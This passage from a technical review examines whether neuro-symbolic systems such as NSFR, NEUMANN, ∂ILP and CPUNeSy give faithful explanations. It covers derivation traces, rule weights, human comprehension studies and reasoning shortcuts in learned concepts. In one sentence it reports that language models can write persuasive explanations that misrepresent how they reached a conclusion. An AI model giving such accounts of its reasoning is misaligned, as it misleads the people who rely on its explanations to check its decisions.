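Here y is the value of the conclusion and $v^{(0)}[f]$ is the starting value of fact f. One backward pass computes all the gradients. For the two circles, obj1 gets a weight of 0.72 and obj2 gets 0.81. In the printed examples for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans, the heat maps highlight the large cube and the large cylinder and leave the other objects dark.

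An ordinary saliency map uses the same kind of derivative but computes it for pixels, so it can't separate the cube's shape from its colour. Shape and colour are separate facts, so each has its own gradient when the derivative is computed for facts. NEUMANN's heat map loses this distinction because it takes the maximum over all the facts about an object. A rule that required a grey object would highlight the same cube. The list of gradients is therefore more useful than the heat map for finding misleading features.

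Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose the pattern is "contains a red object", and an image has two red objects with values of 0.99 and 0.95. Soft-or gives the first object 98% of the gradient, so the heat map shows almost nothing else. Yet if someone removed the first object, the result would fall only to 0.95. Shindo and colleagues show example heat maps but don't report testing whether removing the highlighted objects changes the label.

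### Five premises

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, state the general case for learned rules: people can inspect them, so they make a classifier transparent and comprehensible. For a forward reasoner, the step from readable rules to an explained prediction depends on five premises:

1. The system computes its prediction only through the derivation.
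2. A few rule instances carry most of the value.
3. People can understand the rules.
4. Each predicate means what its name suggests.
5. An account that starts from concepts is enough, even if perception remains opaque.

### Routes around the derivation

NSFR meets the first premise almost by design. Shindo and colleagues define the prediction for an image X as a chain of four functions:

$$p(y \mid X) = f_{\text{pred}}(f_{\text{infer}}(f_{\text{convert}}(f_{\text{percept}}(X))))$$

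The last function only reads the value of the target fact, kp(img). The converter sets this value to 0 at the start, so the detector cannot raise it directly. If two images produce the same starting facts, they get the same label. Other images in a batch can slightly change the value, but only through the rescaling across the batch.

Derivation traces have an advantage over explanations that a system produces after the fact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached a conclusion. A derivation trace can't be wrong in this way because it records the calculation itself.

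The premise is weaker for hybrid systems, where a neural policy can contribute most of a prediction. In the earlier BlendRL example, the agent punches with probability 0.64, of which the neural policy contributes 0.63 and the rules for actions contribute 0.01, or less than 2% of the total. BlendRL also uses rules to decide how much weight the neural policy gets, so a user can at least see that the network was in control because a monkey was close. Those rules don't explain why the network gave punching a high probability.

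A bypass is harder to notice when the network can score the answer directly. The knowledge-graph reasoners built on ComplEx have a direct score for every fact, including the answer. If that score is already high, a derivation may look like the reason for an answer that the system would have given without it. SoftReason also scores every possible fact before its first derivation step. A simple check would be to set the answer's direct score to 0 and see whether the rules still derive the answer.

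### How many rules carry the result

The printed program explains a prediction only if it behaves like the weighted program that the system actually runs. Take three candidate rules: A tests for a red object, B for a triangle and C for a blue object. One model has learned the sharp shares 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and another has the spread-out shares 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Taking the largest share extracts rule B from the first model and rule A from the second. For two images with one object each, the results are:

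| Image | Sharp weights | Extracted rule B | Spread weights | Extracted rule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Red circle | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The extracted rule summarizes the model well when the weights are sharp, but when the weights are spread and the cut-off is 0.5, it gives the opposite label for both images.

The entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i \hat w_i \log \hat w_i$, measures how spread out they are. It is 0 if one rule has all the weight and $\log n$ if $n$ rules share it equally. The two models have entropies of 0.20 and 1.10. NEUMANN learned sharp weights on both the Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR-Hans, so the rules extracted there are probably faithful to the model.

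Sharp weights don't guarantee that a rule is correct. ∂ILP sometimes found a clearer rule when every training label was wrong than when half were wrong. For instance, swapping all the labels for even numbers makes ∂ILP learn the rule for odd numbers with an entropy of 0.

A correct list of a game-playing agent's rules can leave out most of what determines how well it plays. When the same rules were given equal weights, NUDGE played Loot about as badly as random play, so a person who read only the rules could not tell this agent from one that played well.

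Conversely, counting rule instances can make one cause look like many. In the pattern of five objects in a row, one matching pair appears in 12 assignments, and each assignment gets a twelfth of the gradient. The pair therefore looks like 12 small causes unless someone merges the duplicates.

Defenders can reply that this premise is easy to test. A user can run the extracted program and the weighted one on the same images and count how often they disagree. If they rarely disagree, the shorter extracted program is a fair description of the weighted one.

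### Programs that are correct but hard to read

In the experiment with handwritten digits, one of ∂ILP's programs defined "less than" as a general relation between numbers. Another solution was harder to follow. It is shown here with more descriptive names:

```
target ← right_image(X), reached(X)
reached(X) ← succ(Y,X), rung(X,Y)
rung(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), left_image(Y)
rung(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), rung(Y,Z)
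```

Suppose the left image shows 2 and the right image shows 4. The third rule derives rung(3,2), because 3 comes after 2 and the left image shows 2. The fourth rule extends this to rung(4,3). The second rule then derives reached(4), and the first derives the target. The program builds a ladder upwards from the left number and checks whether the right number is on it. If the images are swapped, the ladder starts above 4 and never reaches 2.

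Both programs are correct and have short rules. But the ladder program has no relation that means "less than", because what counts as a rung depends on the left image. ∂ILP names the two helpers pred1 and pred2, so a reader has to work out their meaning from the rules. The training loss does not favor the more readable program.

### Testing whether people understand the rules

Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard in 1988. In his terms, a strong learner expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner must also teach it to people, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes from this that researchers should test whether a rule is comprehensible by checking whether people can use it correctly.

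The first experiment to demonstrate ultra-strong learning disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem. Only one of 22 students could work out the rules from examples. The other 21 answered an average of 1.8 out of seven test questions correctly. After they read the rules that the symbolic system Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.2. A separate group that saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.3, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. However, all the students had a good background in logic programming, which few users of an image classifier have.

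The same researchers had 78 students read short programs about family relations. Students who could give a program a meaningful name answered more questions about it correctly. This fits the trouble with pred1 and pred2, although it may only mean that people can name what they already understand. The benefit of adding a helper predicate was less clear. For the longest program, which defined great-grandparents, a helper that meant "parent" improved scores in one condition, but the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

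Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A symbolic learner called MIPlain had found rules for winning in one, two or three moves. To win in two moves, for example, the player should make a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty.

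The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online. During training, half saw only which moves were right, and the other half also saw explanations based on the rules, as text and as highlighted boards.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant difference |
| Win in two moves | better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

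Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window": an explanation helps if it is simple enough to absorb and makes the task easier than solving it unaided. The rule for one move saves no effort. The rule for three moves expands into seven rules, and people seem to have learned only parts of it.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. With three kinds of position, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. The analysis also excludes participants who started out very good or very bad at the game, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The limit on complexity is also tentative, because Ai and colleagues estimated it from written answers in the same experiment they use to support it.

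Later work varies how people receive the rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends the measures of benefit and harm to the order in which people learn concepts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares learning alone, explanations that language models wrote from learned logic programs, and short explanations by experts. It concludes that the language models' explanations are not yet good enough to teach the strategy, so a fluent English translation of a rule may not be enough for people to use it.

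Defenders can propose keeping programs short, giving helpers familiar names and adapting the explanation to the reader. They can also argue that checking one trace takes less effort than learning a whole strategy, which is plausible for the two circles, where the trace has seven lines. But these studies used rules that are either true or false, while a trace from NSFR also contains degrees of truth. To follow it, a reader has to know that 0.72 is a product of two shape values and that 0.655 is not necessarily a probability. Shindo and colleagues do not report any test of whether people can predict NEUMANN's labels after reading its rules or heat maps.

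### Opaque perception

The fourth premise is that shape(obj1,circle) means that obj1 is a circle. A trace can't confirm this, because it would look the same if the network had learned to use "circle" for squares.

Even when the symbols have the correct meanings, the trace does not explain the detector's outputs. It shows that shape(obj1,circle) has a value of 0.9, but not why the detector assigned that value. If the detector makes a mistake, a trace in which every rule is applied correctly can still end in a wrong label.

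Defenders can answer that people explain themselves in the same way. Someone asked why two objects match can say that both are circles, and few listeners would ask how they recognised a circle. A user can also check that claim by looking at the picture, whereas nobody can check a classifier's hidden layer by looking at it. This defence works well for shapes and colours, but less well for concepts the user can't judge, such as a subtle sign of disease in a scan, where perception may be the only difficult part of the decision.

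How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that starts from concepts is enough to show whether a model relies on grey cubes, but someone who wants to know why it missed a cube in poor light has to examine the detector.

### Checking facts before using them

The same problem arises when the input is text. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *CPUNeSy* that a valid derivation from a misread premise is as convincing as an invented chain of reasoning. A language model proposes facts and rules from a document. A checker then decides which of them a symbolic reasoner may use, and requires each one to have support in the source. The system also withholds its answer if repeated readings of the document disagree.

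When the evidence for a fact is weak, NSFR gives the fact a low value and multiplies it into the result, whereas CPUNeSy either admits the fact or rejects it. Every answer CPUNeSy certifies comes with a derivation that someone else can replay exactly. In NSFR, soft-or adds a little to the value of the best rule instance, so even a trace that looks complete may not reproduce the final number. As is usual with a hard threshold, however, CPUNeSy's answer can't be used to train the model that reads the document.

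CPUNeSy also doesn't allow the language model to propose facts whose predicate appears in the conclusion of a rule. The model therefore can't insert the answer as a premise, and only a rule can produce it. NSFR has a similar safeguard, since kp is not a neural predicate.

The guarantee is that a certified answer follows from the admitted premises, but those premises may still misrepresent the document. On ContractNLI, a collection of questions about contracts, Li and colleagues kept the language model's readings fixed and added a second check against the source. This removed only a quarter of DeepSeek's wrong answers that had survived a vote between two readings, and the system also answered fewer questions. The second check also uses a language model, which can repeat the first one's misreading, and more votes don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

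Withholding answers also gives developers a reason to bring back the bypass. When Li and colleagues sent the withheld cases from a set of medical calculations to the same language model without the checks, accuracy over all questions rose by 13.9 points with one model and 4.9 with another, but the extra answers had no certified derivation.

### Comparison with concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts first and the label second. Its second stage is usually a weighted sum of the concept values $c_k$:

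$$\text{score} = d + \sum_k w_k c_k$$

A linear score is easier to break down than a derivation. Each concept contributes $w_k c_k$, and these contributions plus the constant $d$ add up exactly to the score. The conditions of a rule cannot be separated this way, because how much each one contributes depends on the others.

However, a weighted sum cannot express some simple patterns. Let $c_1$ be 1 if the first object is a circle and 0 if it is a square, and let $c_2$ be the same for the second object. A score for "same shape" should be positive for two circles and for two squares, so

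$$d + w_1 + w_2 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d > 0$$

and it should be negative for one of each, so

$$d + w_1 < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d + w_2 < 0$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that $2d + w_1 + w_2$ is positive, and adding the last two shows that it is negative, so no weights can satisfy all four. The user would have to supply "same shape" as a concept with its own labels, or replace the sum with a network that is harder to read. NSFR builds the relation from the shape facts with one rule that works for any pair of objects.

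The baseline that fed the output of NSFR's detector into a small network shows the drawbacks of the second option. It did poorly on the pattern of five objects in a row, and it didn't show in readable form how it combined the concepts. But a concept bottleneck is probably the better choice when the label, such as a risk score, depends on adding up independent signs.

### Changing a fact, an image or a rule

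A direct way to test an explanation is to change something in it and see how the prediction changes. Suppose a user corrects the detector and marks obj2 as a square, with a value of 1 for square and 0 for circle. The circle instance drops to 0, the square instance rises to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and kp(img) falls from 0.655 to about 0.097. Extrapolating from the gradient alone would give 0.007, because the gradient does not account for the square instance.

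This calculation reveals little about the model beyond the rules themselves, because the result follows from the arithmetic. Changing the image is a better test because it also involves perception. The CLEVR-Hans test set does this for a whole class, and NEUMANN's accuracy held steady there, as expected from its rules. But the test images are new scenes rather than recoloured copies of old ones, so the result shows that the rules hold on average without checking the explanation of any single label.

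Li and colleagues changed the proposed facts instead. They added the target conclusions to the language model's recorded proposals as if they were facts from the source, then enforced the ban on such facts. All the recorded answers stayed the same. In the original runs, however, the ban was only an instruction in the prompt, so the result supports the safeguard more than it supports the earlier answers.

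Editing a rule tests whether the program controls what the system does. In NUDGE's 3Fishes experiment, replacing size with colour in the rule was enough to change which fish the agent ate. The edit was possible because a colour predicate was available and someone already knew the new rule of the game.

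## Concepts that fit the labels but have the wrong meaning

A derivation explains a prediction only if its predicates mean what their names suggest. NSFR fixes those meanings in advance by training on labelled objects. Suppose instead that a network learns shapes from image labels alone, through gradients that pass back through the derivation, and that the rule asks only whether two objects have the same shape:

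```
kp(X) ← in(O1,X), in(O2,X), shape(O1,Z), shape(O2,Z)
```

The labels show which shapes match, but not what any shape is called. Six ways of naming the three shapes fit equally well:

| True shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | circle | circle | square | square | triangle | triangle |
| square | square | triangle | circle | triangle | circle | square |
| triangle | triangle | square | triangle | circle | square | circle |

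Only assignment 1 is intended. If training ends at assignment 4, the network gives two circles high values for shape(obj1,square) and shape(obj2,square). According to the trace, the image then fits because both objects are squares. The label is correct and the rule is applied correctly, but both premises are false. More images would not help, because for any possible image, all six assignments give the same label.

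A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives correct labels under the rules. It does harm when someone reads the trace or reuses the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. If an ambulance then uses the same network with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it might fail to stop for a pedestrian.

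### Reversed digits in ∂ILP

An early case appeared in the ∂ILP experiments. Evans and Grefenstette usually kept the digit network fixed, but in one series they trained the layer that converts its features into digit scores together with the rules. One task was to recognise pairs of images in which the second number is one less than the first. The intended rule uses the successor relation with its arguments reversed. Instead, the network learned to classify each digit n as 9 − n, and the program used the successor relation directly. The network classified a 5 followed by a 4 as a 4 followed by a 5, and the program correctly accepted the pair because succ(4,5) is a background fact.

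Another task, in which the network had to recognise equal digits, is the digit version of the shape example. The network could read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1. When the task was only to recognise zero, it identified zeros reliably but spread its scores over the digits for all other images, because the labels never required it to tell the other digits apart. Evans and Grefenstette saw these results as a promising start for joint learning, but the results are less encouraging for explanations, because a reader of the learned program would have no reason to suspect that the digits were reversed.

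### Counting the assignments that fit

Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as any predictor can, but does not recover the true concepts. To count shortcuts, they assume that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let g be the true concepts of an image, β(g) the label that the rules give for them, and α(g) the concepts that the network reports. The number of assignments that fit is

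$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The set 𝒜 contains every assignment the network can represent. The intended assignment always fits, so a result above 1 means shortcuts exist.

The count depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and the network's architecture. The shape example shows how much the architecture matters. A network that classifies each object separately can assign names to the three shapes in 27 ways, of which six fit. A network that looks at both objects together could treat each of the nine possible pairs differently. For each of the three pairs whose shapes match, it could report any of the three matching pairs, and for each of the other six, any of the six non-matching pairs, so 3³ × 6⁶ = 1,259,712 assignments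 fit.

Gaps in the training data allow more assignments that fit the labels. If no training image combines a square with a triangle, the network can map both shapes to the same concept, and the number of such assignments rises from six to twelve.

Even with complete data, a network may fit every label with the wrong concepts, and a small change to the rules can determine whether this is possible. Suppose the label is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, and the same network reads every bit. The network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 without changing any label when there are two bits, but not when there are three, because three zeros would become three ones and the label would change from 0 to 1.

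This problem can occur whether or not the system reasons with probabilities. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that replacing strict logic with a softened version usually preserves the solutions that give correct labels, including the unintended ones. The argument also applies to a derivation step built from products and soft-or.

### How often training ends in a shortcut

Training does not always find a shortcut that exists. Marconato and colleagues tested how often it does with DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a third system that uses a semantic loss, which penalises outputs that violate the rules. The tasks were the three-bit problem and adding two handwritten digits, with every combination present in the training data. For each system, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the runs had learned a shortcut when the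 network processed all its inputs together, and none had when it processed each input separately.

Separate processing was not enough when the data had gaps. In a harder version of the addition task, the training data contains only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and no pair mixes even and odd digits. For the even digits, it contains these sums:

$$0+6=6, \qquad 2+8=10, \qquad 4+6=10, \qquad 4+8=12$$

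A network can read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and still get all four sums right. Marconato and colleagues count 49 assignments that fit the whole task, but solving the equations in their paper gives 36, because each of the six assignments for the even digits can be combined with any of the six for the odd digits.

The results below are F1 scores, which are 100 for perfect predictions and fall with missed or false detections. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often.

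| Training | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, concepts | Logic Tensor Networks, labels | Logic Tensor Networks, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| + reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| + labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| + digit labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| + all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

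With sums alone, Logic Tensor Networks predicted almost every label correctly but misidentified almost every digit. The third row is more surprising because digit labels for 4 and 9 didn't help until the researchers added the entropy term, even though those labels and the equations in theory determine every other digit. We can find which solutions exist by counting, but gradient descent can still end at a wrong one.

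### rsbench

Label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, so a benchmark must also include the true concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a benchmark that does this. It includes arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, most of which come with a program that generates new data. Before training, a tool called countrss can count the assignments that fit the labels. For the three-bit problem, it finds 24 if the training data is complete and 192 if there is only one example. Both counts exceed the single solution described above because countrss does not require one network to read all the bits in the same way.

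Two of the tests are close to the subject of this report. In Kand-Logic, the system decides whether two Kandinsky-style images follow the same pattern of shapes and colours. In the artificial driving task, it decides which actions are safe, first under ordinary traffic rules and then under the ambulance's rules. The table gives F1 scores:

| System | Kand-Logic, labels | Kand-Logic, concepts | Driving, labels | Driving, concepts | Ambulance, labels |
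|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck, a few concept labels | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network on top of CLIP | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Both systems with built-in rules had poor concepts, and both lost accuracy when the rules changed. The last two rows need a different reading because those networks have no explicit concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from them afterwards with a method that adds noise, and the networks' labels do not depend on the extracted concepts. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, lost the least accuracy under the new rules despite its low concept score.

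A third task, CLE4EVR, is much like the shape example. An image is positive if two objects have the same shape and colour. The rule doesn't depend on which shape or colour they share, so consistently renaming the ten shapes or the ten colours leaves every label unchanged. These renamings are therefore shortcuts too, although Bortolotti and colleagues write that, with complete data, the only shortcuts are those that attribute one object's properties to another.

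### Remedies that fix the meaning

The shape example shows what each remedy can do in principle. For a network that classifies each object separately, the following assignments remain:

| Added to the matching labels | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| a reconstruction loss | 6 |
| a second task, "contains a circle" | 2 |
| a third task, "contains a triangle" | 1 |
| labels for circles only | 2 |
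| labels for circles and squares | 1 |

A reconstruction loss requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts, along with other variables for details such as handwriting style, and needs no extra labels. It stops the network from giving two shapes the same name, because the name would not specify which one to draw. But a network that calls every circle "square" can still learn to draw a circle from the label "square", so all six renamings remain possible. Reconstruction is also difficult for complex images, and in the digit experiment it lowered label scores.

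Training on several tasks that share concepts works better than training on one, because the same concept assignment has to fit all of them. Marconato and colleagues trained on three digit pairs (0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3). With sums alone, the network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. Products rule this out, since 0 × 4 is not 3. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 with sums, 38 with products and 99.8 with both. This approach requires a second task that depends on the same concepts, with labelled examples.

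Extra rules serve the same purpose. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 one at a time. If the network already reads 0 correctly, that sum determines the meaning of 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates this with a program that searches for unintended assignments and adds constraints until no such assignments remain. Someone still has to know constraints that are true and informative.

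Concept labels are the most direct remedy and, according to Bortolotti and colleagues, the only one that works in general. A few can be enough if the rules connect the concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes a single labelled image per digit, which shows what each concept looks like and so distinguishes the correct assignment from others that fit equally well.

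A developer can use concept labels during training or before it. Marconato and colleagues tried both on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts such as "red light" and "road clear". A network that predicts these concepts jointly has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ assignments that fit. All four rows use DeepProbLog for the reasoning:

| Training | Labels (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
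| Action labels + entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels together | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels first, then a frozen network | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The last row shows NSFR's arrangement, which raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered label accuracy by 6.6 points. It also required annotating 16,000 frames. Some of those annotations were poor, especially for left turns, so better ones might reduce the drop in accuracy. Training on both kinds of label together gave equally good concepts with a smaller drop.

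### Models that show their uncertainty

When no remedy is practical, a system can at least indicate that the meanings of its concepts are uncertain. Training it several times can hint at this uncertainty. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a playing-card task in which each card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the three of clubs and the two of spades are both worth 6. Over five runs, accuracy on the final answer converged to the same value, while accuracy in identifying the cards varied widely.

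*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses this variation to reveal uncertainty about the concepts even when the label is certain. BEARS trains several concept networks, encourages them to learn different assignments, and averages their results. Suppose six networks each learn one of the six shape assignments. For an image of two circles, every network derives that the shapes match, so the average probability of that label is 1. But two networks classify the shape as a circle, two as a square and two as a triangle, so each shape gets an average probability of only a third.

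This avoids the need for many concept labels, but it takes several networks instead of one and does not identify the right assignment. A user who needs the correct names still has to supply labels, but can use the low confidence to decide which concepts to label first.

### Does independence prevent this?

BEARS uses several networks because a single one usually predicts each concept independently. For two circles, a model with the right uncertainty would assign a probability of 1/3 each to "both circles", "both squares" and "both triangles". If it predicts the objects independently, with 1/3 for each shape, all nine combinations get a probability of 1/9, and the probability that the shapes match drops to 1/3. Such a model cannot both express its uncertainty about the names and get the label right.

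NSFR's operators have the same limitation. If every shape value is 1/3, each way of matching has the value 0.11, and soft-or raises this only to about 0.12.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues argued that independence biases a system towards choosing one solution with unjustified certainty. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the bias came from using the loss incorrectly, since the earlier work had trained only on examples that satisfy the rule. They tested a traffic light with two lamps, at most one of which may be on, using images of handwritten ones and zeros for "on" and "off". When the training data included violations, the independent model did not show the bias, but a network with one output for each of the four combinations did. In that network, one output received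 most of the probability for all three permitted combinations.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered that the traffic light has no shortcuts. The only forbidden combination is both lamps on, so each violation shows the network exactly what "on" looks like. They used the two-bit problem instead, where the network has to tell whether two digits differ and can swap 0 and 1. All 20 runs of an independent model learned the labels, and 11 of them had swapped the digits.

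They also proved that an independent model can express uncertainty between assignments only if the rules and data completely determine some concepts and leave the others completely free, as when the label depends on the first digit but not the second. The proof covers networks of any size, so a larger one would not help.

More expressive models do not solve the problem automatically. van Krieken and colleagues compared several on both tasks. One of them predicts the digits in sequence, so its second prediction can depend on the first. The uniform loss asks for equal probability on every combination that fits the label. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and every model in the table had at least 99.7% label accuracy:

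| Model and loss | Traffic light, concept accuracy | Two bits, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard loss | 99.9% | 55.0 |
| In sequence, standard loss | 99.9% | 55.0 |
| In sequence, uniform loss | 88.8% | 10.2 |
| One output per combination, uniform loss | 75.7% | 6.6 |

The uniform loss makes the model suitably uncertain when there is a shortcut, but it also spreads probability over wrong answers when there is none. A developer therefore has to know whether a shortcut exists, and a tool like countrss can help them check.

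The two sides mostly describe different tasks. Assuming that concepts are independent does little harm if the labels determine the concepts, as Faronius and Dos Martires found, but otherwise it prevents a model from representing its uncertainty accurately. Systems also don't have to make this assumption. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list several that represent dependent concepts, and *Moose* (2026) describes one that replaces independent predictions with a diffusion model.

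### Learned rules and pretrained concepts

Learning the rules together with the concepts makes shortcuts easier to form. If the rule "contains a red object" is fixed, the network at least learns from the labels to tell red from other colours. If the rule is also learned, and "contains a blue object" is another candidate, the network can classify red objects as blue and training can select the second rule. The learned rule can then have a weight close to 1 and still refer to the wrong colour. The reversed digits in ∂ILP arose this way. Marconato and colleagues expected the same problem in later systems that learn both parts, but left the question to future work.

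Learning the concepts before the rules is safer. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a concept model with labels for 15% of the data, froze it and passed its output to rule learners. The model identified size correctly 97.4% of the time and colour 78.7%. Popper, a symbolic rule learner, still reached a perfect F1 score on three kinds of rule, such as "a blue sphere and a yellow cube". Imperfect concepts can therefore be good enough for rule learning if their names are right.

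Foundation models provide concepts without new annotation, but Marra and colleagues warn that these concepts may carry over mismatches in meaning from pretraining. Such a mismatch differs from a shortcut because pretraining fixed the concept's meaning before the task's labels were used. In ViPlan, for example, "next to" may have had different meanings in a vision-language model and the simulator. A user can detect this by checking the model's answers on a few labelled pairs. If a developer then adjusts the concepts using only the task's labels, shortcuts become possible again.

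### Leakage and confounded data

Concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover, can look like a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the true pattern requires two large objects of the same shape, but the rules mention only shape. A network trained through the derivation could give large circles a circle value of 0.9 and small ones 0.5. Multiplying these values gives 0.81 for two large circles, 0.45 for a large and a small one, and 0.25 for two small ones, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels all three pairs correctly. "Circle" still refers to circles, but its value also encodes size, and a reader would mistake the 0.5 for doubt about the shape. Rounding the values to true or false would remove the extra information and show that the rules are incomplete.

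Confounded data can lead to a wrong rule even when every concept is correct. In CLEVR-Hans, a model may recognise grey correctly but learn a rule that wrongly requires the large cube to be grey. Images with cubes of other colours can correct this mistake, but no set of images can correct the renamed shapes. The two faults can also occur together, as with the digit shortcuts, which gaps in the training data made possible.

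NSFR's pretrained predicates avoid shortcuts for shape, colour and closeness, the concepts that have their own labels. They also avoid leakage from the pattern labels, because those labels never reach the detector or the valuation functions.

The system is only partly protected against confounding. The function for closeby takes only positions as input, so it cannot learn to rely on colour. The detector, however, takes the whole image as input, and if every triangle in its training data were red, it might learn to identify triangles by their colour. Shindo and colleagues trained it on randomly generated figures, which makes such a link unlikely.
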